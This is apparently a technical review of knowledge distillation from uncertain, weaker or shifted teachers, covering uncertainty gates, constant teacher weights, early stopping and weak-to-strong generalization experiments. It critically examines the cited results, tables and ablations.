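In the semi-supervised experiments, only some images have labels. The student trains on those and acts as its own teacher for the rest. It guesses the label of a lightly altered copy of an image, then learns to give the same answer for a heavily altered copy. There is no distribution shift. Liu and colleagues added the conformal gate to three existing methods, which already filter the guesses by confidence.

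The gate raised average accuracy in all 27 combinations of method, dataset and number of labels. With 40 labels for the ten classes of CIFAR-10, FixMatch improved from 64.2% to 70.2%, though the standard deviations were 4.6 and 3.3 points. With 2,500 labels for CIFAR-100, FlexMatch improved from 63.6% to 69.2%, with standard deviations of only 1.0 and 0.5 points. These results are more consistent than the distillation results, and the baselines are the ordinary versions of the methods, with no bad outside teacher that could lower their accuracy.

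The conformal guarantee can't explain the improvement, however, because Liu and colleagues calibrated on the same labelled images they used to train the model. A model usually fits its training images better than new ones, so the calibration scores are too low and the prediction sets are too small.

Scores that are too low can also produce empty sets. For ten classes, the weight formula, $\exp(-8(|\mathcal C|-1)/9)$, gives an empty set a weight of 2.4, compared with 1 for a set with one label. Unless the code handles this case, the images on which the model is least confident could count the most.

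### Steering angles

For the driving experiment, Liu and colleagues used about 63,000 dashcam images, each with the steering angle at that moment. The teacher received the colour image, a depth map and an edge map, and the student only the colour image. They trained the teacher on clean data, then added noise (standard deviation 0.1) to 30% of the colour images for the student, leaving the depth and edge maps clean. The score is the share of predictions within a set limit of the true angle, averaged over limits of 1.5, 3, 7.5 and 15 degrees.

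| Method | Ungated | Gated |
|---|---|---|
| Plain distillation | 73.5 | 76.8 |
| FitNet (features) | 72.4 | 76.2 |
| PKT (features) | 72.8 | 75.9 |
| FT (features) | 73.1 | 76.4 |

The student scored 71.8% when trained on labels alone, below the teacher's 78.5%, and even ungated distillation helped. Both versions of the paper give the same figures.

The gate as described can't have produced the gated student's score of 76.8%, although that score looks like the gate's best result, at 3.3 points above plain distillation and 5.0 above labels alone. As explained earlier, the gate's conformal interval has the same length for every image, so comparing that length with a threshold gives every image the same weight, either 1 or 0. If the weight is 1, the method is the same as plain distillation and the student should score about 73.5%. If it is 0, the student learns from labels alone and should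 score about 71.8%.

So the gain must have another source. The code may differ from the description, for example by scaling the interval to the difficulty of each image. Or the gated students may have had better settings or luckier runs. The table has no error bars, so luck can't be ruled out.

Another possible explanation is that the gate gave every image the same weight. Liu and colleagues list four thresholds, the same 1.5, 3, 7.5 and 15 degrees that they use for scoring. If they averaged the resulting weights, and the interval was shorter than some thresholds but not others, every image would get the same weight, either 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75. The gate would then be a smaller constant teacher weight, which is the comparison that the image experiments lack. Whatever the explanation, the result is not evidence for weighting a teacher by its uncertainty.

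### Pretrained forecasters on unfamiliar data

Dey and colleagues studied a less artificial shift. Their teachers, TimesFM and Chronos, are large forecasting models pretrained on many kinds of time series. Dey and colleagues applied them without further training to five datasets:

- weather in the German city of Jena, recorded every ten minutes;
- daily carbon exchange over cropland in the American Midwest, generated by a simulation model;
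- daily soil moisture at a depth of 50 cm, from 42 stations in Colorado;
- ETTm1 and ETTh1, two standard datasets on the temperature of electricity transformers.

The student had about 300,000 parameters, compared with 200 million for TimesFM. It took 96 time steps as input and forecast up to 36 more. Its loss gave a weight of 1 to the difference between its forecast and the true values, and 0.3 to the difference between its forecast and the teachers' combined forecast. The router divided the teachers' weight between them, and the adaptive temperature served as the gate.

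An ablation, which removes parts of a method to see what each contributes, covered all the datasets except soil moisture. The figures are root-mean-square errors (RMSE), averaged here over three forecasting distances and measured in standard deviations of the target. Always predicting the target's average would therefore give an RMSE of about 1 on data like the training set.

| Dataset | Fixed weights | Router | Router and gate |
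|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon exchange | 0.225 | 0.178 | 0.152 |
| Weather | 0.199 | 0.177 | 0.142 |
| ETTm1 | 0.843 | 0.792 | 0.770 |
| ETTh1 | 0.786 | 0.815 | 0.768 |

Adding the gate to the router reduced the error by 14% on carbon exchange, 20% on weather, 3% on ETTm1 and 6% on ETTh1. The benefit depended heavily on how far ahead the student had to forecast. On carbon exchange, the error fell by 32% at 6 days and 2% at 36 days. For the shortest forecasts on ETTm1, the gate increased the error by 5%.

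These are sizeable gains over a student that relies too heavily on its teachers. But the ablation doesn't include a student trained only on the labels, so we can't tell from it whether the teachers helped at all.

On carbon exchange, the full method nearly amounts to training a student without teachers. The temperatures averaged about 16,000 for TimesFM and 19,000 for Chronos, which left the teachers only a few billionths of their weight, so the student in effect learned from the true values alone. Its lower error therefore shows how much the teachers had been hurting the other students. Dey and colleagues instead interpret it as evidence that the student extracted useful temporal knowledge from teachers that forecast badly.

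The teachers' own errors on this dataset are hard to believe. They range from 427 to 514, hundreds of times the error of always predicting the average. Dey and colleagues attribute this to pretraining on smoother data, but unfamiliar patterns alone would hardly put a forecast hundreds of standard deviations from the truth, whereas a mix-up of units could.

The fixed-weight student's error supports this suspicion. With a weight of 1 on the true labels and 0.3 on the teachers' forecast, the student's best forecast lies $0.3/1.3$, or 23%, of the way from the truth to the teachers' forecast. The student should have been off by about 100, unless the two teachers' errors nearly cancelled. Its actual error was about 0.2, so it can't have trained on forecasts as bad as those in the table.

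For weather, there is a comparison with labels alone. Dey and colleagues varied the constant weight on the teachers and measured the error of forecasts three hours ahead on validation data, averaging three runs:

| Constant teacher weight | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMSE | 0.199 | 0.187 | 0.203 | 0.235 | 0.304 | 0.387 |

At a weight of 0.1, the teachers reduced the error by 6%, more than the variation between runs would explain. At 0.3, the weight in all the main experiments, the student did slightly worse than with no teacher. The adaptive gate didn't prevent this, although it was meant to make the choice of constant matter less. These figures may understate how well the final method works, because Dey and colleagues later removed an upper limit on the temperature, which they expect to help at high weights.

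The same test shows that a constant of 0.1 would have been a stronger baseline for the ablation, where every configuration uses 0.3. It also makes the gate's 20% gain on weather hard to explain. The average temperatures there were 1.00 and 1.17, which lower the teachers' total weight by only about 12%. Such a small reduction seems unlikely to have had such a large effect, unless occasional spikes in temperature matter more than these averages suggest.

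On the weather validation data, Chronos beat TimesFM in 36% of the calmest stretches but in only 18% of the most volatile ones, so one would expect a good router to favour TimesFM more when the weather is volatile. Instead, TimesFM's average share fell slightly, from 0.67 in the calmest quarter of the data to 0.62 in the most volatile. This isn't necessarily a mistake, because the router learns from the ratio of the teachers' squared errors and not from which teacher wins, but the routing does not look well targeted either. Adding Moirai as a third teacher raised the error by about 2%.

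When forecasting soil moisture 6, 12 and 18 days ahead, the full method had errors of 0.198, 0.203 and 0.217, compared with 0.235, 0.242 and 0.301 for the best of four standard forecasting networks trained without a teacher. The method also beat those networks on the other datasets except ETTh1, where iTransformer, one of the four, was better no matter how far ahead the forecast was. The soil moisture result shows that the whole system forecasts well, but it doesn't show how much the teachers or the gate contributed, because the four networks differ from the student in more than the lack of a teacher and there is no ablation on that dataset.

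### Passing the uncertainty on

A gate makes the student rely more on the true label when the teacher is uncertain. Calibrated Uncertainty Distillation, Kim and colleagues' method, does almost the opposite by reshaping the teacher's uncertainty to make it more informative and then passing it on to the student.

Suppose a blurry photograph is labelled "cat", and the teacher gives 60% to cat and 40% to lynx. A gate that reduces the teacher's weight when it is uncertain would move the student towards 100% cat, whereas training on the teacher's probabilities would teach it the 60–40 split. The split is the better target if the photograph is ambiguous, but the label is better if the teacher is uncertain because it hasn't learned to distinguish cats from lynxes.

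Distribution shift favours the gate because it brings more inputs that the teacher hasn't learned to classify. But it also makes the teacher's confidence less reliable, and both gating and learning from the teacher's uncertainty depend on that confidence. If the teacher confidently labels a cat as a lynx, the gate stays open and the student has no sign of uncertainty to learn from. Recalibrating the teacher for the new domain could help with both problems, but it would require some labels from that domain.

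To compare the two approaches directly, researchers could train students from the same recalibrated teacher, with and without a gate, and test them on familiar and shifted data. The experiments by Liu and colleagues and by Dey and colleagues don't make this comparison, because their ungated students learned from teachers that hadn't been recalibrated. Recalibrating those teachers might have prevented some of the harm that the gates prevented.

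## Experiments with weaker teachers and no uncertainty weighting

In the noisy-photograph experiments, plain distillation from teachers worse than the labels-only student usually lowered accuracy, perhaps because the teachers had too much weight. Two studies from 2026 show that a weaker teacher can help without a gate if its overall weight or the timing is right. Measuring uncertainty is therefore justified only if a gate improves on these results.

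### Weaker teachers in language-model pretraining

Lu and Liu (2026), in *Strong Teacher Not Needed?*, studied pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns to predict the next token in a large body of text. They trained 24 teachers, combining four sizes (0.7, 1.7, 3.8 and 8.0 billion parameters) with six amounts of text, from 10 to 300 billion tokens. Their main student had 1.7 billion parameters and trained on 50 billion tokens. Its loss was

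$$(1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{next token}}+\alpha\,L_{\text{teacher}},$$

with forward KL as the teacher loss and the same $\alpha$ for every token. For each teacher they tried six values of $\alpha$ from 0.2 to 1. The comparison student had no teacher ($\alpha=0$) but saw the same data in the same order.

They measured the students' in-domain perplexity, out-of-distribution perplexity and downstream accuracy. Perplexity is the exponential of the average log loss per token, so lower is better. The in-domain test used held-out text from FineWeb-Edu, the educational web text that all the models trained on. The out-of-distribution test used 11 other collections, including computer code, court cases and text in several languages. The downstream test used 15 multiple-choice benchmarks. The table gives percentage improvements over the student with no teacher, at the best $\alpha$ for each test.

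| Teacher's parameters and training tokens | In-domain | Out-of-distribution | Downstream |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7B, 10B | −2.9 | −3.2 | −0.5 |
| 0.7B, 30B | −1.2 | −0.5 | +1.3 |
| 0.7B, 50B | −0.3 | +1.6 | +0.7 |
| 0.7B, 300B | +0.9 | +4.4 | +1.5 |
| 1.7B, 50B (same as student) | +1.0 | +3.5 | +1.5 |
| 1.7B, 300B | +3.3 | +7.6 | +4.3 |
| 8.0B, 30B | +3.2 | +5.4 | +4.3 |
| 8.0B, 100B | +4.2 | +8.9 | +3.2 |
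| 8.0B, 300B | +4.0 | +7.2 | +2.8 |

The 0.7B teacher trained on 300 billion tokens had slightly worse perplexity than the student with no teacher, both in-domain (12.5 versus 12.2) and out-of-distribution (16.1 versus 15.7). Distillation from it still lowered the student's out-of-distribution perplexity by 4.4%. A teacher can help even on text it predicts badly. On one collection of code, the 0.7B teacher trained on 50 billion tokens had a perplexity of 30.6, against 20.8 for the student with no teacher, yet distillation from it lowered the student's perplexity to 19.4.

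The downstream gains from weak teachers are less certain. Lu and Liu trained two models of each size on 50 billion tokens, one as a teacher and one as a baseline, with different random seeds. The two 3.8B models scored 42.9% and 42.2%, a relative difference of 1.7%, so an improvement of 1.3% could easily be due to chance. Choosing the best of six values of $\alpha$ on the same benchmarks also exaggerates the teacher's benefit. Perplexity differed by only about 1% between the paired runs, which makes the larger out-of-distribution gains more convincing.

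Those gains also persisted in longer training. When teacher and student both trained on 300 billion tokens with $\alpha=0.2$, the 0.7B teacher improved out-of-distribution perplexity by 2.4% but worsened in-domain perplexity by 0.8%. With 50 billion tokens and an 8.0B student, a 0.7B teacher improved out-of-distribution perplexity by 1.4% and worsened in-domain perplexity by 3.2%.

These experiments test a gap between the student's training data and the data it is later tested on. Teachers and students all learned from the same pool of text, so the experiments don't cover teachers from another domain.

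### When a stronger teacher makes a worse student

Training the 8.0B teacher on 300 billion tokens instead of 100 billion improved it but reduced the student's out-of-distribution gain from 8.9% to 7.2%. The downstream gain peaked earlier, at 30 billion tokens, although the later decline is no larger than the difference between the two 3.8B runs. All these students beat the one trained without a teacher.

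In *Distillation Scaling Laws*, Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) used models of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters and also found that improving the teacher eventually makes the student worse. As the teacher improved, the student's output distribution moved further from the teacher's. They attribute this to a gap in learning capacity, which includes both what the student can represent and how well it can be optimised. A gate based on the teacher's uncertainty wouldn't detect this problem, because the teacher may be confident and correct about things the student can't learn.

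The two studies disagree about whether a teacher's loss is enough to predict its value to a student. Busbridge and colleagues found that a teacher's size and training data affected the student's loss only through the teacher's own loss. Lu and Liu found much the same in-domain when $\alpha$ was high, but on out-of-distribution text, smaller models trained on more data could be better teachers than larger models with lower in-domain loss.

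### How much a constant weight can do

With a weak teacher, the choice of $\alpha$ often determines whether distillation helps or harms the student. The next table compares students that learned only from the teacher ($\alpha=1$) with students trained at the best $\alpha$, again as percentage improvements in perplexity over training without a teacher.

| Teacher | In-domain, teacher only | In-domain, best $\alpha$ | Out-of-distribution, teacher only | Out-of-distribution, best $\alpha$ |
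|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7B, 10B | −68.7 | −2.9 | −146.5 | −3.2 |
| 0.7B, 300B | −7.0 | +0.9 | −5.2 | +4.4 |
| 1.7B, 50B | −5.9 | +1.0 | −5.6 | +3.5 |
| 8.0B, 300B | +3.9 | +4.0 | +6.8 | +7.2 |

The 1.7B teacher trained on 50 billion tokens, the student's twin, harmed the student when it was the only source of targets but helped when its targets were mixed with the actual next tokens. An experiment that compared a gate only with $\alpha=1$ could therefore report an out-of-distribution improvement of about nine percentage points that a constant $\alpha$ below 1 would also have achieved.

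For teachers trained on 50 billion tokens, the best in-domain $\alpha$ rose from 0.2 for the 0.7B teacher to 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 for the larger ones, which matches the formula for the best share. The weakest teachers did best at 0.2, the smallest value tested, so a smaller weight might have removed the remaining harm. A fully tuned constant $\alpha$ should never do much worse than training without a teacher, because it can be set to zero.

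Peng, Lv and colleagues (2024) report a similar improvement in *Pre-training Distillation for Large Language Models*. They distilled a 1.9B student from a 9B teacher that was still far from fully trained. With $\alpha=1$, the student's average benchmark score was 3.9% below that of a student with no teacher. Lowering $\alpha$ to 0.1 and changing how they truncated the teacher's probabilities together raised the score to 0.5% above that baseline.

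They also used a fully trained teacher to compare a fixed temperature with one that adapted to each token's entropy. A fixed temperature of 0.5 improved the average score by 2.7%, and the adaptive temperature improved it by 2.8%. The adaptive rule sharpened uncertain outputs instead of lowering their weight, so this comparison doesn't test a gate. But the similar gains show that adjusting the temperature for each token may add little once the fixed value is well chosen.

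None of these gains accounts for the compute used to train the teacher. In a rough comparison using Lu and Liu's models, a 1.7B model trained without a teacher on 100 billion tokens had about 8% lower in-domain perplexity and 11% lower out-of-distribution perplexity than one trained on 50 billion. Training an identical model first to act as the teacher improved perplexity by only 1.0% in-domain and 3.5% out-of-distribution, so someone with no teacher would gain far more by training the student for twice as long. Busbridge and colleagues likewise recommend ordinary training when a teacher would serve only one student. A weak teacher is most attractive when it already exists, for example as last year's model.

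### Weaker teachers in image training

In *Weak-to-Strong Knowledge Distillation Accelerates Visual Learning*, Li, Chai and Heide (2026) used weaker teachers to speed up training. They kept the true labels at full weight throughout, while the teacher's weight rose briefly, stayed constant and then fell. They also switched the teacher off permanently once the student had matched or beaten it in two consecutive validation checks.

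They count how many epochs the student needs to reach a chosen accuracy. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, the target was 65%. They distinguish three regimes of teacher strength:

| Regime | Teacher → student | Mean teacher entropy | Epochs without teacher → with teacher | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too weak | MobileNetV3-S → ResNet-50 | 2.574 | 19 → 37 | 0.51× |
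| Suitably weaker | ResNet-18 → ResNet-50 | 2.230 | 19 → 4 | 4.75× |
| Too strong | ResNet-50 → MobileNetV2 | 1.910 | 60 → 57 | 1.05× |

Li, Chai and Heide define a suitable teacher as one whose accuracy is up to 15% below the student's. They argue that the weakest teacher's high-entropy targets carry too little information, while the strongest teacher's sharp targets are too hard for a small student to learn. But the table row for the too-strong teacher uses a different student, so that comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the teacher's strength.

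The entropies would not be much use for gating. If they are in natural-log units, the linear gate described earlier would give the three teachers average weights of 0.63, 0.68 and 0.72. The teacher that nearly doubled the training time and the one that cut it by almost four fifths would get similar weights, and the teacher that made almost no difference would get the most.

An object-detection experiment gives cleaner evidence that the teacher's strength matters, because only the teacher's stage of training changed while both architectures stayed the same. Without a teacher, the student took 10 epochs to reach a score of 20 on AP50, a measure of detection accuracy. With teachers that scored 12.8, 19.5 and 26.2, it took 9, 6 and 9 epochs respectively. The student peaked at 22.55 without a teacher, so only the middle teacher was moderately below that level. However, the stopping rule would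 normally keep a stronger teacher on for longer, so teaching time still changes along with strength.

The speed-ups are for reaching intermediate targets, well before the end of training. The 4.75× speed-up used the Muon optimiser; the same teacher and student gave 1.62× with SGD and 2.86× with AdamW. Across the 11 classification experiments with suitable teachers, final accuracy changed by between −0.57 and +0.61 points. Under Muon, the ResNet-50 student ended at 77.11% with or without the ResNet-18 teacher.

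The stopping rule can't explain the faster start either. It switches the teacher off only when the student catches up, and the ResNet-18 teacher's accuracy was 70.73%, so the student reached the 65% target while the teacher was still on. The rule can only affect later training, and in a separate comparison, switching the teacher off did prevent it from holding the student back late in training. The rule protects poorly against a teacher that is too weak, because a harmful teacher can delay the student from catching up.

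### When to stop using the teacher

Stopping distillation early is an older idea. Cho and Hariharan (2019), in *On the Efficacy of Knowledge Distillation*, found that distillation on ImageNet helped at first but later reduced accuracy. When they dropped the teacher partway through and continued training on the labels alone, every student beat one trained without a teacher.

Rawat, Sadhanala and colleagues (2024), in *A Little Help Goes a Long Way*, tested this with a weak teacher in language-model pretraining. The teacher had 1.5 billion parameters and the student 2.8 billion, and the teacher's weight was 0.667 while it was on. Training took 208,000 steps, and the scores are averages over 28 tasks:

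| Steps with the teacher | 0 | 20,000 | 36,000 | 60,000 | 208,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 47.32 | 47.40 | 47.94 | 47.99 | 44.39 |

Using the teacher throughout training lowered the average score by almost three points. Stopping its use at 36,000 steps avoided that loss and added 0.62 points over no teacher. Most of that gain came from LAMBADA, a word-prediction task, where the score rose from 36.2 to 48.3. The average gain on the other 27 tasks was about 0.2. Fading the teacher out over 4,000 steps rather than abruptly lowered the average to 47.11 in one version and 47.75 in another, so a difference of 0.6 may be mostly chance. After further training on specific tasks, however, the early-stopped student was ahead on all six benchmarks tested.

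Rawat and colleagues explain early stopping as a kind of implicit gate. Neural networks tend to learn easy examples first, and a weak teacher is mostly right about those. Stopping early lets the student benefit from the teacher on easy examples before it learns the teacher's mistakes on harder ones.

Their results on trivia questions fit this account. They split the questions into thirds by how well the teacher did on them. At 36,000 steps, the distilled student answered 67% of the easiest third correctly, compared with 63% for the student with no teacher, and did slightly worse than that student on the other two thirds. When the teacher stayed on until the end of training, the student answered 14% of the middle third and 11% of the hardest third correctly, half the scores of the student with no teacher (28% and 22%). The early-stopped student scored 27% and 23% on the same two thirds.

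But 0.667 is a high weight for a weak teacher, and Rawat and colleagues don't report results for a student trained with a smaller constant weight. Lu and Liu used their weak teachers until the end of training, at $\alpha=0.2$, and still saw out-of-distribution gains. They also found that a high $\alpha$ made the loss fall faster at the start with every teacher, but with weak teachers the final loss was higher than with a low $\alpha$. Starting with a high weight and lowering it later may therefore work better than keeping either weight constant.

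Peng and colleagues found some evidence for this, although with a stronger teacher. The average score improved by 4.1% when they lowered $\alpha$ steadily from 1 to 0, by 1.5% when they held $\alpha$ at 0.5, and by 1.1% when they raised $\alpha$ from 0 to 1. The teacher's average weight was the same in all three cases, so the differences must come from the timing or from chance.

### Whether the teacher makes different mistakes

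To help, a weaker teacher has to be right, or at least closer to right, on some tokens where the student would be wrong. Lu and Liu looked for such tokens by checking whether the actual next token was among the ten most likely predictions of the teacher and of a student trained without one. It was in only the teacher's top ten on about 2–5% of tokens, and in only the student's on about 2–4%. Even with a 0.5B teacher, the teacher-only share was 2.3%.

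Distillation improved perplexity by 30–40% on the tokens that only the teacher got right and worsened it by 55–65% on those that only a student trained without a teacher got right. Lu and Liu conclude that the teacher supplied new information on the first group and misled the student on the second. But selecting tokens this way exaggerates the harm. The student trained without a teacher got some of the second group right by luck, and another student trained the same way from a different random seed would probably do worse on them. Comparing the distilled student with this second one would show how much of the harm came from the teacher.

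They also grouped tokens by the entropy of a student trained without a teacher. Distillation at the best $\alpha$ improved perplexity by about 4–12% on the highest-entropy tokens and by at most about 1% on the lowest-entropy ones. If the teacher is also uncertain on the high-entropy tokens, as seems likely, an entropy gate would lower the teacher's weight where distillation helps most.

### Why these methods are serious rivals to a gate

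A constant weight can provide much of a gate's benefit, even though it is the same whether the teacher is right or wrong. In the earlier case where the teacher was good on half the examples and poor on the rest, the best constant weight achieved 64% of the ideal gate's improvement over using the label alone. A real gate would achieve less than the ideal one because its measure of uncertainty is imperfect.

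Switching the teacher off early can also undo confident errors, which an uncertainty gate lets through. In the earlier example, the teacher predicts 16 when the true value is 10, and an open gate keeps the student's best prediction at 13 throughout training. Without the teacher, the student can move towards 10 in the remaining steps.

Both alternatives depend on true labels and need tuning. Lu and Liu trained six students per teacher to choose $\alpha$, so a gate that worked well without such a search would save a lot of computation. A gate can also help more when a teacher is reliable on one part of the data and unreliable on another, because a constant $\alpha$ is the same for both parts. Neither 2026 study tests that case, since each compares teachers that are better or worse overall.

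## Experiments in which the weak teacher is the only source of labels

With no true labels, putting a smaller constant weight on the teacher's labels has little effect, and those labels are a poor guide to when to stop training. A designer can still choose which examples to use, choose between teachers, or let the student overrule the teacher.

### The original weak-to-strong experiments

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI designed the experiment that later work copies. They wanted to know whether people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, so they used a small model to represent the people and a large one to represent the AI system. Their GPT-4-family models are long out of date, so the results are now mainly of historical interest.

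They fine-tuned the small model on half of a labelled dataset, used it to label the other half, and fine-tuned the large model on those labels alone. A second copy of the large model trained on the true labels and served as the ceiling. Their measure of success is the performance gap recovered:

$$\text{PGR}=\frac{\text{student}-\text{teacher}}{\text{ceiling}-\text{teacher}}.$$

If the teacher scores 60%, the student 70% and the ceiling 80%, the PGR is 50%. It is zero when the student matches its teacher and negative when the student does worse. It can exaggerate small differences. If the ceiling were 62%, a student that beat its teacher by one percentage point would have a PGR of 50%.

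On 22 text-classification datasets, ordinary training recovered more than 20% of the gap even with very weak teachers, and often more than 50% with the largest students. When the task was to predict which chatbot answers people prefer, it recovered only about 10%. The students copied some of their teachers' errors. On the text datasets, stopping when true accuracy peaked would have raised the PGR by 15 points over training to the end, but finding that peak requires true labels. Larger students copied fewer errors, which fits the theorem that ties a student's gain to its failure to fit the teacher.

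To discourage copying, Burns and colleagues added a confidence loss. For a yes-or-no question, let $f$ be the student's probability of "yes", $f_w$ the teacher's, and $\hat f$ the student's own answer rounded to 0 or 1. With CE for cross-entropy, the loss is

$$L=(1-\alpha)\,\text{CE}(f,f_w)+\alpha\,\text{CE}(f,\hat f).$$

This is the same as training on a single blended target, $(1-\alpha)f_w+\alpha\hat f$. The weight $\alpha$ rises from 0 over the first fifth of training, reaching 0.75 for the largest students. At that weight, if the teacher assigns "yes" a probability of 0.9 and the student leans towards "no", which counts as 0, the target is $0.25\times0.9$, or about 0.23, and training pushes the student further towards "no". The target always falls on the same side of 0.5 as the student's own answer when $\alpha=0.75$.

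The confidence loss uses the same $\alpha$ for every example, regardless of the teacher's uncertainty, so it is not an uncertainty gate. If the student's own answer is right, the loss can override even a confident teacher error. With the weakest teacher and the largest student, it raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80%. With small students, it did slightly worse than ordinary training.

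They also tried a method much closer to a gate, keeping only the 5–20% of examples in each class on which the teacher was most confident. Although the teacher's confidence was usually well calibrated, this helped only when the labels were very bad, at about 60% accuracy, and stopped helping at 70–80%. They describe these experiments as preliminary and not carefully tuned.

A rough calculation gives a similar cut-off. With random errors and two balanced classes, a label that is right with probability $a$ carries about $(2a-1)^2$ times as much information as a correct one. At 60% accuracy, the full dataset is about as informative as 4% of it with correct labels, so a correctly labelled tenth would be better. At 80% accuracy, the figure rises to 36%, so keeping a fifth of the labels loses information even if all of them are right. Real teachers also make systematic errors, which a student cannot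 average out, so filtering may help at somewhat higher accuracies than this calculation suggests.

### When the teacher labels unfamiliar images

In those experiments, the teacher and student were trained on data from the same source. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) trained the teacher on one kind of data and used it to label another. They then trained the student on those labels and tested it on more data of the second kind.

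The first test used ImageNet-C, which contains ImageNet photographs with 19 kinds of distortion. The teacher was AlexNet, an image network from 2012, and the student was a classifier on top of a much stronger pretrained network. The student recovered about 74% of the gap on undistorted photographs but did worse than its teacher on 11 of the 19 distortions.

That count comes from averaging two versions of the experiment. The PGR was negative for 6 distortions with AlexNet unchanged and for 14 with its final layer retrained. On each of the 11 distortions, the teacher's accuracy was below 25%, and the student's was at most about two points lower.

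The main experiments used three datasets with more natural shifts: wildlife photographs from new camera locations (iWildCam), tissue slides from new hospitals (Camelyon17) and satellite images from a later period (FMoW). The student was a linear classifier on a frozen pretrained network. The table gives the PGR in percent.

| Method | ImageNet, no shift | Average of three shifted datasets |
|---|---|---|
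| One teacher, ordinary training | 61.0 | 1.8 |
| One teacher, confidence loss | 68.1 | 2.8 |
| Three teachers, equal weights | 62.0 | 10.4 |
| Three teachers, RAVEN | 66.3 | 16.1 |

The confidence loss was the best of these four on ImageNet but almost useless on the shifted data. It reinforces whatever the student has learned so far, and after a shift the student has probably learned more mistakes. But the two columns come from different datasets, so the shift may not account for the whole drop.

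RAVEN, the method Jeon and colleagues propose, did best under shift, but its students were still much less accurate than students trained on true labels. Averaged over the three datasets, accuracy was 45.6% for the teachers, 52.0% for RAVEN's students, and 84.1% for students trained on true labels.

All these experiments train and test the student on matching data, so they don't show what happens when the data changes again after training. *Learning Stable Predictors from Weak Supervision under Distribution Shift* (Shoeibi, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) gives a genetics example of such a change. The predictions of a model trained on indirect labels had a rank correlation with those labels of 0.44 on matching data, 0.40 on another cell line and 0.01 at a later time.

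### How RAVEN chooses between teachers

RAVEN's three teachers are copies of AlexNet trained from different random seeds. Their accuracies were within about two points of the average on familiar data but had a standard deviation of 6.6 points on the wildlife photographs, so the choice of teacher mattered much more there.

The student's target for an image $x$ is a weighted average of the teachers' predictions $f_i(x)$, with weights $\theta_i$ that sum to one. Its cross-entropy loss then splits into one part per teacher:

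$$L=\sum_i\theta_i\,C_i,$$

where $C_i$ is the student's average loss against teacher $i$ alone. Each training step adjusts both the student and the weights to lower $L$, which moves weight towards the teacher whose labels the student already predicts best. Suppose the student gives an animal 70% for deer and 20% for elk. A teacher that is certain of deer contributes a loss of 0.36, and one that is certain of elk contributes 1.61, so this image shifts weight to the first teacher.

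At the start of training, this rule would favour whichever teacher happened to resemble an untrained student. RAVEN therefore begins by training the student only on images on which all the teachers agree, and gives the teachers equal weights. This phase lasts for 10%, 20% or 50% of training, depending on tuning. Afterwards the student trains on all the images and the weights can change.

The weights depend on agreement with the student, not on the teachers' uncertainty or accuracy. If two teachers share a mistake, the student may learn it from them and then give less weight to the third teacher, which was right. A teacher that gave every image the same label would be the easiest for the student to predict. The paper's theoretical argument assumes that the teachers' average already resembles the best teacher, so it doesn't rule out such failures.

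RAVEN usually gave the most weight to the best teacher. When it didn't, the teachers' accuracies were further apart, with a standard deviation of 9.8 points on the wildlife photographs, compared with 7.1 when it did, and 6.9 compared with 3.4 on the tissue slides. RAVEN therefore tended to favor the wrong teacher when that mistake was most harmful.

In an ablation of RAVEN, one teacher gave a PGR of 1.8%, three with equal weights gave 10.4%, three with learned weights gave 14.3%, and the full method gave 16.1%. Plain averaging therefore accounted for about 60% of the improvement over a single teacher. Training on the best teacher alone did about as well as RAVEN, at 15.0%, but identifying that teacher requires true labels, which RAVEN does not need.

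### One weight per teacher or one per example

A gate normally gives each example its own weight, and RAVEN can do this too. Jeon and colleagues tested a version with a separate weight for every combination of teacher and image:

| Dataset | PGR, weight per teacher and image | PGR, one weight per teacher |
|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | 9.4 | 16.3 |
| Camelyon17 | 21.4 | 22.0 |
| FMoW | 4.4 | 10.1 |
| Average | 11.7 | 16.1 |

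The finer weights lost most of the benefit and, at 10.4%, were barely better than equal weights. In principle they should do at least as well as a single weight per teacher, because they could all take the same value for a given teacher. Jeon and colleagues blame the difficulty of optimising so many weights.

Another explanation is that a single image provides little evidence about which teacher to trust. Without a true label, that image's weights can lower the loss only by favouring the teacher that already agrees with the student, which confirms the student's guess. Using one weight per teacher pools evidence from thousands of images, so a teacher that is usually right can gain weight even on images where the student disagrees with it.

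In another variant, a small network set the weights for each image, apparently from the student's internal representation of it. Accuracy averaged 52.9%, compared with 52.8% when each teacher had one weight for all images. Using the same network for every image removed the harm, but adapting the weights to each image added almost nothing.

These experiments suggest that finer weights are not necessarily better. When the teachers differ mainly in overall quality, finding the best one may be enough. However, the experiments do not directly test an entropy gate, because RAVEN learns its weights instead of calculating them from the teachers' uncertainty.

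### Text and preferences

Jeon and colleagues also trained language models as students. One task was judging the sentiment of Amazon reviews by unfamiliar reviewers. In another, the teachers learned from Indian medical exam questions and labelled American ones. For the last two rows below, the teachers judged which of two answers was better, and the student learned to write answers of the preferred kind. All figures are PGRs under shift, in percent.

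| Task and student | One teacher | Confidence loss | Equal weights | RAVEN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, Llama-3.1-8B | 10.9 | 0.5 | 7.0 | 74.6 |
| Reviews, Qwen2.5-7B | 30.4 | 17.6 | 29.2 | 85.9 |
| Reviews, Qwen2.5-14B | 49.7 | 48.0 | 44.8 | 53.6 |
| Medical exams, Meditron-7B | 17.9 | 30.5 | −2.6 | 42.6 |
| Medical exams, Meditron-70B | 17.5 | 17.2 | 3.6 | 19.0 |
| Helpfulness to harmlessness | 21.8 | – | 40.6 | 58.9 |
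| Summaries to human-like chat | 40.6 | – | 41.5 | 50.5 |

The first two rows are the best evidence that RAVEN helps on text. Under shift, it raised accuracy by about 2.5 points over a single teacher, with standard deviations of around 0.1. Without a shift, the same two students gained only 0.2 and 0.3 points on reviews. The shifted experiments also had more training data, which may have contributed to their larger gains. Equal weights, which helped a lot with images, did slightly worse than a single teacher on all three review tasks.

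The medical results are much less certain. With Meditron-7B, the teacher scored 25.7%, RAVEN's student 26.5% and the student trained on true labels 27.6%, so the PGR of 42.6% represents a gain of less than one percentage point over the teacher.

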